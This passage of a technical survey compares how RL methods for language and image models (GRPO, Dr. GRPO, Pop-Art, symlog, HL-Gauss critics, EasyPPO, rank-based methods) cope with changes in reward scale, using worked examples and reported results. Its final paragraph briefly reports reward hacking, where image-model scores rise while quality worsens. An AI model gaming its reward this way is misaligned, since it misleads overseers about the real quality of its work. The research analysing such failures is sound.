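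$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Subtracting the group mean is almost the same as RLOO. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that it gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the leave-one-out advantage for a group of $G$ responses, a constant that the learning rate can absorb. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how the method responds to scale. If every reward $R$ in the group becomes $aR + b$ with positive $a$, the mean $\mu$ becomes $a\mu + b$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ becomes $a\sigma$, so both $a$ and $b$ cancel. *SetGRPO* (2026) confirmed this numerically by applying four such transformations to stored groups of responses.

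In the two-state example, with one attempt at each action:

| | A, good | A, bad | B, good | B, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, original returns | +0.2 | −0.2 | +2 | −2 |
| RLOO, returns × 100 | +20 | −20 | +200 | −200 |
| Group mean, returns × 100 | +10 | −10 | +100 | −100 |
| Group normalisation, either scale | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

(Some programs divide by $n-1$ rather than $n$ when they compute the standard deviation, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does. The last row would then be ±0.71, still at either scale.)

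So GRPO uses numerical scores without a lagging critic or an update that grows with the rewards. However, the constant $\epsilon$ limits how far the rewards can shrink before the advantages shrink too. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a 500-fold fall in reward scale like the one in ACE would reduce A's standard deviation to 0.0002 and its advantages to ±0.67. After a 10,000-fold fall, the advantages would be only ±0.09.

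Changes in reward scale can also alter the relative weight of the KL penalty, depending on where the algorithm applies it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that GRPO usually adds the penalty as a separate loss term, while RLOO includes it in the reward. In RLOO, a hundredfold rise in the raw reward therefore reduces the penalty's weight relative to the reward by a factor of a hundred. In GRPO, the penalty keeps its relative weight because the advantages stay the same size.

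When a task adds up several rewards, group normalisation, like hard labels, cancels a change of scale only if all the rewards change by the same factor. *MO-GRPO* (2025) normalises each reward within the group before adding them, and proves that separate changes to each reward's scale and offset then have no effect.

### The debate over dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by each group's standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this gives extra weight to prompts with a small standard deviation, where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops both this division and GRPO's division by response length. The main benefit they measured was shorter incorrect answers. They attribute the growth in length to dividing by response length, so their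 experiment provides little evidence about dividing by the standard deviation.

Without the division, the update again grows and shrinks with the rewards. That risk is small in the setting Liu and colleagues studied, where a program awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, because those units don't drift. But the spread of the rewards still changes as the policy improves, and here group normalisation protects less than it seems to. Bay and Yearick prove that for such rewards, GRPO's update on a prompt is

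$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and incorrect responses. Dr. GRPO's update has $\sigma^2$ in place of $\sigma$. In the earlier example, where the success rate rises from 50% to 99%, GRPO's update therefore becomes about 5 times smaller in a large group and Dr. GRPO's about 25 times smaller, if the gradients stay similar. In groups of eight, about 92% of groups at that success rate contain only correct answers, and these produce no update in either method. Group normalisation cancels a change of units, but it cannot restore disagreement that has disappeared.

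The extra weight on extreme prompts is modest when rewards are 0 or 1. In a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, $\sigma$ lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the weights differ by a factor of at most 1.5. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that $1/\sigma$ in actual training was about 17% larger for the hardest prompts than for easy ones. With graded rewards, this factor has no fixed limit. In the two-state example, dividing by $\sigma$ gives A ten times more weight relative to B. Zhou and colleagues give the practical example of programs for graphics processors, where one kind of task may allow a speed-up of about 1 and another more than 100. Subtracting only the group mean would let the second kind dominate training.

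A small spread in a group's scores can come from small reward units or from responses of nearly equal quality, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. If the responses are nearly equal, dividing by the spread mainly amplifies noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved both quality and diversity when a reward model gave noisy, graded scores, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's update, and this bound grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that the division also pushes a model towards overconfidence when it has to predict uncertain outcomes.

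Dividing by the group's spread can also enlarge a bonus that an engineer meant to keep small. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses agents that receive a minor bonus for good predictions in addition to the main reward. When every attempt in a group fails, the bonus can supply most of the spread, and the division scales it up to full size, whatever coefficient the engineer chose.

Training results are mixed on whether to drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with one billion parameters reached 52.6% accuracy on school mathematics with GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs with Dr. GRPO. The gap between the methods was about as large as the gap between the two Dr. GRPO runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports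 a gain of 0.06 on its main score from dropping the division. The clearest counterexample is in *GDPO* (2026), which trained a model to call software tools with separate rewards for correctness and format. Over five runs, the model trained with GRPO produced the right format 76% of the time on average, but without the division it never did. Bay and Yearick also found in a simulation that GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled.

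These experiments measure final performance, so they do not show how either choice handles a change in reward scale during a run. Judging by the algebra, it is better to keep the division if the reward units may drift, and to drop it if the units are fixed and the scores are noisy.

One compromise is to subtract each group's mean but divide by a single number for the whole batch. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this when training a model to answer questions about sets of nearly identical photographs. The method gives more weight to a photograph when the model answers the others in its set correctly, and dividing by each group's own spread would cancel that weight. In the two-state example, dividing the RLOO advantages by their root mean square gives ±0.14 in A and ±1.41 in B, both before and after all rewards rise a hundredfold, so B keeps its greater weight. But if only B's rewards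 rise a hundredfold, A's advantages drop to ±0.0014 and the policy almost stops learning there. Dividing by a batch-wide number therefore protects only against drift that all tasks share, while dividing by each group's spread also handles drift that differs between tasks.

### What each method leaves unchanged

The table shows whether the policy update stays the same when every return for a task changes in the same way. The PPO entries are for PPO without advantage normalisation.

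| Method | Add a constant | Multiply by a positive number | Apply any strictly increasing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a raw critic | Only after the critic adapts | No | No |
| Pairwise differences (P3O) | Yes | No | No |
| Group mean (RLOO, Dr. GRPO) | Yes | No | No |
| Group normalisation (GRPO) | Yes | Yes, apart from $\epsilon$ | Only with two distinct reward values |
| Win rates within a group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
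| Hard-label pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The win-rate row applies when a program decides each win by comparing scores. Pref-GRPO, the image-generation method of Wang, Li and colleagues, uses a judge model to pick the winner, so it has no scores to transform.

The exception for GRPO covers many practical cases. If a group contains only two different rewards, such as 0 and 1, any strictly increasing function acts on them as a positive affine transformation, which the normalisation cancels. With two responses per group, GRPO gives +1 to the better and −1 to the worse however far apart their rewards are, which is the same information as a hard label. Ranking can therefore add protection only when a group contains at least three different rewards.

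Ranking the responses also protects against nonlinear changes that preserve their order. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the scoring program then starts to report ten to the power of each score, giving 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. GRPO's advantages change from −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 to −0.66, −0.64, −0.42 and 1.72. The third response moves from above average to below it, so training lowers its probability instead of raising it. Each response's win rate, the share of the other responses it beats, stays the same, at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

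Ranking also limits the effect of outliers, as it does in evolution strategies. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that as one reward in a group of $G$ grows without limit, its advantage approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$ and the others approach $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$. In a group of eight, the limits are 2.65 and −0.38, so the seven ordinary responses' advantages become almost identical. Normalised win rates would instead give the outlier 1.53 and keep neighbouring responses 0.44 apart. However, an outlier caused by a scoring error would still rank first and receive the largest advantage.

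Li and colleagues get similar protection while keeping some information about size. They measure each reward's distance $u$ from a robust estimate of the group's centre and replace it with

$$\frac{u}{\sqrt{1 + (u/\kappa)^2}}$$

which can never exceed $\kappa$. But $\kappa$ is in reward units, so it suits one reward scale. With $\kappa = 1$, distances of 0.5 and 1 become 0.45 and 0.71. After a hundredfold rise, the distances are 50 and 100, and both become almost exactly 1.

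## Normalising the critic instead of removing it

A critic lags when the reward scale drifts because it learns in reward units. Rescaling its targets throughout training, so that their mean stays near 0 and their standard deviation near 1, can prevent a hundredfold rise in returns from producing enormous errors. PPO can then keep its critic and the information in the sizes of the rewards.

### Pop-Art's two steps

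Van Hasselt and colleagues call their method Pop-Art, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The critic's last layer predicts a normalised value, and the program converts it back into reward units:

$$V(s) = \sigma\,\big(w^\top h_\theta(s) + b\big) + \mu$$

The "Art" step keeps running averages of the targets and their squares. When a new target $G$ arrives, the program computes

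$$\mu' = (1-\beta)\mu + \beta G, \qquad \nu' = (1-\beta)\nu + \beta G^2, \qquad \sigma' = \sqrt{\nu' - \mu'^2}$$

On its own, this would change the critic's prediction for every state, because $V$ depends on $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The "Pop" step prevents that by rewriting the last layer:

$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

Putting the new values into the first formula gives exactly the old $V(s)$. The critic then trains on the normalised target, $(G - \mu')/\sigma'$.

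In the two-state example, with all four returns equally common, $\mu$ is 5.5 and $\sigma$ is about 4.56. After a hundredfold rise they become 550 and 456, once the running averages have caught up. If the critic has not yet trained on the new returns, its errors are:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 100 | 1,000 |
| Prediction | 1 | 10 |
| Error in reward units | −99 | −990 |
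| Normalised correct value | −0.99 | +0.99 |
| Normalised prediction | −1.21 | −1.19 |
| Normalised error | −0.22 | −2.17 |

The normalised errors and the last layer's gradient are about ten times their usual size. The lower layers' gradients are about a tenth of their usual size, because the rewritten $w$ is a hundred times smaller. Without normalisation, the gradients in every layer would be about a thousand times their usual size.

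Pop-Art preserves the critic's predictions, so they are still wrong, but the critic can correct them much faster. In the earlier Adam example, a last-layer weight had to grow from 0.1 to 10, which took about 33,000 updates. Pop-Art shrinks that weight to 0.001, so it only has to grow back to 0.1, which takes about 330 updates.

The Pop step does harm under this kind of drift. If the program had updated $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and left the last layer alone, the predictions would have immediately jumped to the correct values, 100 and 1,000. Van Hasselt and colleagues justify the step by assuming that one surprising target gives little reason to doubt the predictions for other states. That assumption is sensible when an agent finds a new, large reward in a game, but wrong when an engineer multiplies every reward by 100. A single return isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

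The parameter $\beta$ sets how quickly the averages adapt. It also limits the absolute value of the normalised targets to at most $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.0001$, the limit is about 100, however large the return.

Pop-Art adapts more slowly to a fall in reward scale than to a rise. With $\beta = 0.0003$, $\sigma$ comes within a factor of two of its new value about 380 returns after a hundredfold rise, but only about 30,000 returns after a hundredfold fall, because the old squared returns dominate the average until their weight has decayed almost to zero. Shrinking rewards like those in ACE are therefore the harder case, although a decline spread over a long run gives the averages more time to adjust.

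### Pop-Art's experiments

Van Hasselt and colleagues first tested Pop-Art on a regression problem. A small network had to read binary numbers between 0 and 1,023 and output their values, but every thousandth example was 65,535. They tuned three versions separately and ran each 50 times. Plain gradient descent needed a small learning rate to stay stable when the large number appeared, so it learned the small numbers slowly. Normalisation without the Pop step allowed a learning rate ten times higher, but each appearance of the large number shifted all the other predictions and raised their errors. Pop-Art used the same higher learning rate and did much better than both. This problem suits the Pop step because the correct answers for the small numbers never change.

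They then trained Double DQN, a variant of DQN, on 57 Atari games. With the original rewards, the median gradient norms for 95% of the games spanned more than six orders of magnitude. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 reduced this range to almost four orders, and using Pop-Art on unclipped rewards reduced it to less than two. Pop-Art scored at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was 0.4% of the gap between random and human play, but the mean was 34% because Pop-Art scored much higher on a few games, such as *Centipede* and *Gopher*.

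Performance was much worse in other games, including *Video Pinball* and *Star Gunner*. The unclipped rewards themselves may explain some of the declines. In *Time Pilot*, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a valuable mothership and advance quickly to the next level, while the agent with clipped rewards shot at everything and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute this to the discount factor, which made both agents ignore rewards more than about a dozen seconds ahead.

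Those agents used Q-learning. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) applied the method to an actor-critic system, which is closer to PPO. They also divided the policy's advantages by $\sigma$, so neither the actor's nor the critic's updates grow with the rewards. They trained one policy on all 57 Atari games, with a separate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each game. On unclipped rewards, its median score was 107.0% of human level, compared with 0.3% without Pop-Art. A control with a separate value output for each game but no normalisation did no better than the plain system, so the gain did not come from a larger network.

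This is strong evidence that an actor-critic method can cope with large differences in scale. Some of those differences arose during training, as in *Crazy Climber* and *Q\*bert*, where the running statistics changed by several orders of magnitude as the policy improved. But much of the benefit probably came from preventing high-scoring games from dominating the others, and the experiment does not separate this from the benefit of tracking each game's drift.

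### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues leave the critic's predictions in reward units and divide its temporal-difference errors by

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\text{Var}(R) + \text{Var}(\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[G^2]}$$

where $R$ is the reward for one step. The discount factor $\gamma$ has a variance because they set it to zero on the last step of each attempt. The formula approximates the spread of the errors early in training. They could have measured the errors directly, but a critic's errors shrink as it improves, and dividing by their spread would keep amplifying whatever noise remained.

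The method has no parameters to tune, because it computes its statistics from all the data since training began. This makes the statistics steady but slow to adapt, especially when returns fall. If returns in the two-state example dropped to a hundredth of their old size, $\sigma$ would still be about 16 times too large after 99 times as many new returns as old ones. Return-based scaling also doesn't reduce how far the predictions have to change. If returns rose a hundredfold, the last-layer weight from the Adam example would still have to grow from 0.1 to 10.

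Schaul and colleagues tested this normalisation with a Q-learning agent on 57 Atari games, with one run per game. It made no meaningful difference for an agent with a single value output, which they think is mainly because Adam already handled the scale. It helped a great deal when one network had ten value outputs, one for each pairing of five discount factors with clipped or unclipped rewards. Adam can't rebalance those outputs in the layers they share, or rebalance examples within a batch.

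Slow statistics helped in the game *Asterix*, where the score counter resets at one million and gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000. Pop-Art's scale jumped after these resets and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed, while return-based scaling stayed stable. How quickly the statistics should adapt therefore depends on whether an extreme return is a one-off or the start of a new scale.

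### Symlog and classification

A fixed transformation of the targets avoids running statistics altogether. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, use one in DreamerV3, a system that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined attempts. They object that running statistics keep changing the critic's targets. Their alternative is the symmetric logarithm:

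$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

The critic predicts the symlog of the return, and the program applies the inverse function to recover the value. After the hundredfold rise, the critic's error on the symlog scale is about 3.9 in state A and 4.5 in state B, instead of 99 and 990 on the raw scale.

Symlog compression biases value estimates when returns are random. If a state returns 0 or 100 with equal probability, its value is 50. A critic trained with squared error on symlog targets predicts the average of 0 and 4.62, which converts back to about 9. Symlog also barely compresses small returns, because it is almost the identity near zero. If returns fall 500-fold, from 0.01 to 0.00002, their symlog values shrink by almost the same factor.

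For random returns, Hafner and colleagues turn value prediction into classification. The critic assigns probabilities to fixed values, called bins, and its prediction is their probability-weighted average. In the two-hot version, each target becomes a mixture of the two nearest bins. With bins at 0 and 10, a return of 3 becomes 70% on 0 and 30% on 10. Cross-entropy training compares only the probabilities, so the gradient at the network's output stays within fixed limits however large the return is. Because the average is in reward units, the critic can learn the correct value of 50 in the random example.

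Bins can represent only a limited range, so DreamerV3 spaces them exponentially, from about −485 million to +485 million. Bins far from zero are widely spaced, but the prediction can still fall between them.

HL-Gauss spreads each target over several neighbouring bins. It centres a bell curve of fixed width on the return and gives each bin the share of the curve that falls inside it. The loss is therefore smaller for a near miss than for a distant one. According to *Stop Regressing* (2024), HL-Gauss beat squared error on about three quarters of 60 Atari games, and by at least 10% on half of them.

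*Start Classifying* (2026) uses PPO with an HL-Gauss critic to train language models on mathematics. Average accuracy over five competition benchmarks was 15.88% with a squared-error critic, 17.55% with a two-hot critic and 18.74% with the HL-Gauss critic. A critic that assigned each return to a single bin reached only 14.86%, so having more outputs did not by itself improve accuracy. The HL-Gauss critic also estimated the chance of success more accurately on the same partial solutions.

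The rewards in that experiment were 0 or 1, so the right range for the bins was obvious from the start. The range would be harder to choose if the reward scale drifted. With 101 evenly spaced bins between −0.1 and 1.1, returns of 100 and 1,000 would both lie far above the top bin, and the critic could not represent the difference between them. If rewards shrank to between 0 and 0.01, their whole range would be narrower than one bin.

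### Percentile scaling

The methods so far mainly stabilise the critic, but the size of the returns also affects the policy through the balance between advantages and an entropy bonus. DreamerV3 handles this by measuring the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in each batch. It smooths this distance over time to get $S$, and divides the advantages by

$$\max(1, S)$$

A scale based on percentiles is less sensitive to a few extreme returns than one based on the minimum and maximum. In the two-state example, a hundredfold rise in rewards increases $S$ from about 10 to about 1,000, so the bonus keeps its relative weight once $S$ has adjusted.

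Hafner and colleagues set the floor of 1 to avoid amplifying noise when rewards are rare, a problem they find in dividing by the standard deviation. But with the floor, the method stops compensating for shrinking returns once their range drops below 1. If returns in the example fell to a hundredth of their size, $S$ would be about 0.1, and the advantages would be ten times smaller relative to the entropy bonus than before.

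### DreamerV3's techniques in PPO

DreamerV3 beat PPO across a wide range of tasks with one set of hyperparameters, but its learned model of the environment could explain much of that advantage. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested DreamerV3's other techniques without that model by adding them to ordinary PPO. These techniques were symlog, two-hot targets, percentile scaling, a penalty that keeps the critic close to its own recent average, and a small amount of random action. The tests covered 57 Atari games, with three runs each, and 35 simulated control tasks, with five runs each.

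Turning off reward clipping in Atari made ordinary PPO perform much worse, and adding the full set of techniques recovered most of the lost performance. With clipping on, PPO performed about equally well with and without the techniques. On the control tasks, where returns always lie between 0 and 1,000, the techniques made PPO worse. They are therefore useful replacements for reward clipping, but they did not improve PPO in general.

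Symlog was responsible for most of the recovery. Adding it alone greatly improved PPO on unclipped rewards, and it was the only part of the full set whose removal hurt performance on Atari. This is some of the most direct evidence that PPO's critic can work with returns of very different sizes, because Sullivan and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for every game, and the highest possible scores range from 10 points to 89 million.

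Two-hot targets hurt PPO, even when combined with symlog, whereas they helped in *Start Classifying*. The range of the bins may explain part of the difference, since Sullivan and colleagues found that it significantly affected performance. Without symlog, they had to spread 255 bins from −15,000 to 15,000 to cover every unclipped game, which puts neighbouring bins about 118 points apart. In a game where the best score is 10, all returns fall between two bins.

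Percentile scaling helped slightly on unclipped rewards and worked best alongside PPO's usual advantage normalisation. Normalising a batch after dividing it by $S$ cancels the division, so the order of the two operations matters. The averaging of $S$ also had to be slowed down, because fast averaging sometimes made returns on the control tasks fall to zero.

### EasyPPO

Zhou and colleagues published EasyPPO in September 2026 to deal with a different problem of scale. As described earlier, return noise adds to the critic's gradients even when its predictions are right, so prompts with noisy returns can dominate its training. EasyPPO multiplies each prompt's critic loss by a weight

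$$w(s) \propto \frac{1}{\max(\hat\sigma(s),\, \varepsilon)}$$

where $\hat\sigma(s)$ is the standard deviation of the returns in a group of responses to that prompt, and $\varepsilon$ stops the weight from becoming enormous when the returns are nearly equal. The program scales the weights so that they average 1 over the batch. Without the floor, weighting makes the noise part of the average squared gradient the same for every prompt, apart from differences in the length of the feature vector. Since the weights are positive, the best prediction for each prompt is still its average return.

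In the two-state example, the standard deviations are 0.1 and 1, so A's weight is 1.82 and B's is 0.18. After all returns rise a hundredfold, the standard deviations are 10 and 100, and the weights do not change. EasyPPO balances the two states at either scale, but the total loss still grows 10,000-fold once the critic has adapted, as it does in ordinary PPO. The method therefore corrects differences across prompts but not drift over time. If the reward scale fell far enough, every standard deviation would drop below the fixed $\varepsilon$ and all prompts would get the same weight.

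EasyPPO makes two other changes. Training programs often exclude responses that hit the length limit, because their rewards are misleading. EasyPPO excludes them from the policy's update but keeps them in the critic's. When Zhou and colleagues excluded them from both, the policy had no direct incentive to finish its answers, and the share of unfinished answers approached 100%. EasyPPO also splits each batch into four for the critic's updates, so that when an outlier triggers gradient clipping, the clipping affects only a quarter of the batch.

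They trained language models with nine billion parameters on three tasks: FrontierCS, which gives graded scores to programs; AIME24, a mathematics competition; and Search-R1, in which the model answers questions with a search tool. All the baselines were forms of PPO. One used the HL-Gauss critic from *Start Classifying*, and another was *VAPO* (2025), which trains the critic before the policy starts to change and adjusts $\lambda$ to the length of each response. The table gives each method's best validation score out of 100:

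| | FrontierCS | AIME24 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, unfinished responses only in the critic's update | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| PPO with HL-Gauss critic | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO's relative gains over PPO were 14.89%, 2.28% and 9.47%. The ranking of the scores is uncertain, because each method had one run per task and EasyPPO beat the second-best method by between 0.89 and 1.46 points. The evidence on stability is stronger. EasyPPO was the only method that did not collapse on any task. Zhou and colleagues repeated the FrontierCS comparison with three runs each of EasyPPO and the strongest baseline there, and two of the baseline runs collapsed but none of the EasyPPO runs did.

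A further test on FrontierCS isolated the effect of the weighting. Without it, the score dropped and then recovered with one critic update per batch, but collapsed permanently with four. With the weighting, training kept its gains in both cases. The HL-Gauss critic performed worse than ordinary PPO on two of the three tasks, so its advantage in *Start Classifying* may not carry over to other set-ups.

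### Stabilised critics against critic-free methods

EasyPPO's experiments include no critic-free method. Other work from 2025 and 2026 compares methods with and without a critic, but it tests GRPO and related methods instead of DPO, and uses rewards with a fixed range.

*VAPO* reports a score of 60.4 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, more than 10 points above DAPO, a critic-free method that compares rewards within a group as GRPO does. Plain PPO scored only 5. The system combines at least seven changes, some unrelated to the critic, such as extra training on correct answers. The result therefore shows that a PPO-based system can beat a good critic-free one, but not how much of the gain comes from a better critic. In *Start Classifying*, where the critic's loss was the main difference between the PPO versions, DAPO scored 16.00%, about the same as PPO with squared error and below the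 18.74% of PPO with an HL-Gauss critic.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, prevent extreme predictions by building the reward range into the critic. If $z(s)$ is the output of its last layer, the prediction is

$$V(s) = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z(s)\right)$$

which always lies between the smallest and largest possible reward. In a small test with rewards of 0 or 1, an ordinary critic made predictions outside that range and training became unstable, while the bounded critic stayed stable. On about 40,300 mathematics problems, their full method beat both a strong critic-based baseline and Dr. GRPO. It sampled one response per prompt where Dr. GRPO sampled 16, with the same total number of responses. Like classification with fixed bins, this critic needs to know the range in advance. If rewards rose a hundredfold,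 it could not predict the new values at all until someone changed $R_{\max}$.

They also advise against normalising advantages over a batch. Like GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, this normalisation amplifies noise when the real differences are small, as they are once the policy nears the optimum. The advice is good for rewards in fixed units, but following it removes one of PPO's main protections against a change of units.

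The broadest comparison, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that whether a critic helps depends on how much data each update uses. It covers more than 1,200 runs of PPO and GRPO on simulated control, mathematics and computer-terminal tasks. PPO generally led when batches were small. On the terminal tasks, it led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update and tied with GRPO at 2,048. In mathematics, PPO led at the two smallest batch sizes, and GRPO tied or led at the two largest. A critic can also save computation. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the processor time.

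Wei and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between noise and bias. A critic reduces the noise in the policy's gradient, which matters most in small batches. But a larger batch can't average away the bias that the critic's errors cause when $\lambda$ is below 1. Accordingly, GRPO overtook PPO most clearly when PPO relied heavily on the critic's predictions for later states. A drifting reward scale would add to the critic's errors, which should let GRPO catch up at smaller batch sizes. This prediction remains untested because all the rewards in these runs lay between 0 and 1.

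## Experiments that compare ranked and numerical rewards

A ranked method can beat PPO because it has no critic, because it ignores reward sizes, or for a reason unrelated to either. ACE differs from PPO in both respects, so its results cannot separate their effects. Most other experiments change only one of the two, usually by comparing ranked and numerical rewards in methods that have no critic.

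### Routing and scheduling

Pan and colleagues took several existing neural networks for routing and scheduling and trained each with its original form of REINFORCE and, separately, with Preference Optimization. The REINFORCE versions take their baselines from other solutions rather than from a learned value function. The Attention Model (AM) uses solutions from an earlier version of the same network, and POMO uses the average of several solutions to the same problem. The experiment therefore tests whether discarding reward sizes helps, but not whether removing a critic does. The relevant drift is that the differences between solutions shrink as a network improves.

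For problems with 100 locations, the table shows how much longer the resulting routes were than those of a strong conventional solver. In TSP, one salesman visits every city, while in CVRP, vehicles with limited capacity deliver to customers.

| Network | TSP, REINFORCE | TSP, preferences | CVRP, REINFORCE | CVRP, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 3.40% | 2.86% | 7.69% | 6.82% |
| Sym-NCO | 0.39% | 0.28% | 2.07% | 1.88% |
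| POMO | 0.15% | 0.07% | 1.76% | 1.37% |
| Pointerformer | 0.15% | 0.06% | – | – |

Preference Optimization also learned 1.5 to 2.5 times faster than REINFORCE on POMO, Sym-NCO and Pointerformer. With POMO and Sym-NCO, 80 epochs gave about the same result as 200 with REINFORCE. In a longer POMO run, it reached an average route length of 7.785 after 400 epochs, while REINFORCE needed up to 1,600.

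If shrinking reward differences limit REINFORCE, ranks should help most when solutions are already close to optimal. The four networks roughly followed this pattern on TSP. With preferences, the excess route length fell by 16% for AM, which was furthest from the optimum, and by 60% for Pointerformer. But AM followed the opposite pattern across problem sizes. With 20 cities, its routes were only 0.28% too long under REINFORCE and 0.33% too long with preferences. On CVRP with 20 customers, the excess rose from 4.40% to 4.60%. Preferences helped a little with 50 locations and more with 100. Pan and colleagues give one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs, so the worse results on the smallest problems could be due to chance.

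Pointerformer's result is the hardest to explain by reward scale, because its version of REINFORCE already normalises rewards. If normalisation keeps the advantages at a steady size, something else must explain why training on preferences reduced the excess length from 0.15% to 0.06%.

Pan and colleagues show that REINFORCE's advantages bunch around zero in a trained model, while those of Preference Optimization stay spread out. Small advantages are not necessarily harmful, because Adam can restore the size of the update if they shrink equally on every problem. But if solutions to some problems become nearly equal in reward before others do, those problems get less weight in the update, and Adam can't correct that. Ranks give every problem similar weight, which may explain part of the benefit of Preference Optimization.

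Exploration could also explain the gain. The networks trained with preferences had higher entropy early in training, meaning that they tried a more varied set of solutions, which could speed up learning whatever caused the variety. Pan and colleagues argue that adding a bonus for the entropy of whole solutions to REINFORCE is impractical, but other researchers have added a bonus at each step. A REINFORCE run with a per-step bonus, tuned to match the entropy of Preference Optimization, would show how much of the gain comes from exploration.

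The shape of the loss also affects learning. Pan and colleagues tried four preference models on TSP with 100 cities. All four used the same rankings, but their learning curves differed, which scale invariance cannot explain.

Tuning may also have favoured the preference-based method. Pan and colleagues tried seven temperatures for each combination of problem and network, and used different preference models for different problems. They mostly took the other settings from the original implementations, whose designers had chosen those settings for REINFORCE.

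The advantage extends to other tasks, but it is often small. On a factory scheduling problem with 100 jobs, preferences reduced the average completion time from 91.5 to 91.1. On 1,000-city routing with an added tree search, REINFORCE did slightly better, with an excess of 5.10% compared with 5.23% for preferences.

### Ranks against standardised scores

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, made a more controlled comparison using language models. Both of their methods sample eight responses per prompt and score them with the same reward model. GRPO standardises the scores. GOPO, the new method, sorts the responses and assigns evenly spaced advantages:

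$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4\,(\rho(i) - 1)}{G - 1}$$

Here $\rho(i)$ is the rank of response $i$, with 1 for the best, and $G$ is the number of responses. The best response always gets 2 and the worst −2. Neither method has a critic, and GRPO's standardisation cancels changes of scale. Any difference in results must therefore come from the spacing of the advantages or their overall size.

The experiments covered summarisation, chat and instruction following, with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. GOPO matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. On summarisation, for example, the smallest model needed 250 steps instead of 500.

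GPT-5 then compared responses from the two methods after equal numbers of training steps. With the largest model, GPT-5 preferred GOPO's summaries to GRPO's in 52% to 61% of cases, depending on the training step and the randomness of sampling. In chat the range was 46% to 59%, and GRPO won in five of the 24 settings. Using ranks therefore gave a modest improvement in quality and a larger one in speed.

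The speed may partly come from larger advantages. The mean square of GOPO's advantages is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

which is 1.71 for eight responses, compared with 1 for GRPO. On average, then, GOPO's advantages are about 31% larger. Choi and colleagues prove that this increases the variance of the gradient, and they observe that GOPO moves away from the original model faster.

Adam would not fully cancel this difference, because the loss also contains a KL penalty, which does not grow with the advantages. Relative to the advantages, GOPO's penalty is about 24% weaker than GRPO's, and a weaker penalty would also let the reward rise faster. Standardising the ranks would remove this difference. *ArenaRL* (2026) converts ranks from a tournament between responses into numbers from 0 to 1 and then standardises them, which gives a mean square of 1. Repeating GOPO's experiment with standardised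 ranks, or comparing GOPO and GRPO at equal KL divergence, would show how much of the speed-up comes from ranking.

### Image scores converted into win rates

Pref-GRPO also compares ranks with standardised scores, but its main experiment changes the reward model as well. The baseline uses the UnifiedReward model, which scores each image separately, while Pref-GRPO uses a model that compares images in pairs. On UniGenBench, a test of how well images match their descriptions, Pref-GRPO scored 69.46 and the baseline 63.62.

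GRPO's normalisation can inflate trivial differences between nearly equal image scores. Wang, Li and colleagues call this "illusory advantage" and argue that it causes the baseline's reward hacking, in which scores rise while the images get worse. With a second reward model, HPSv2, the scores were even closer together and image quality collapsed sooner, at around step 160. This fits their explanation, although other differences between the two reward models could also have caused the earlier collapse. Pref-GRPO standardises its win rates too, so smaller advantages cannot explain its stability.

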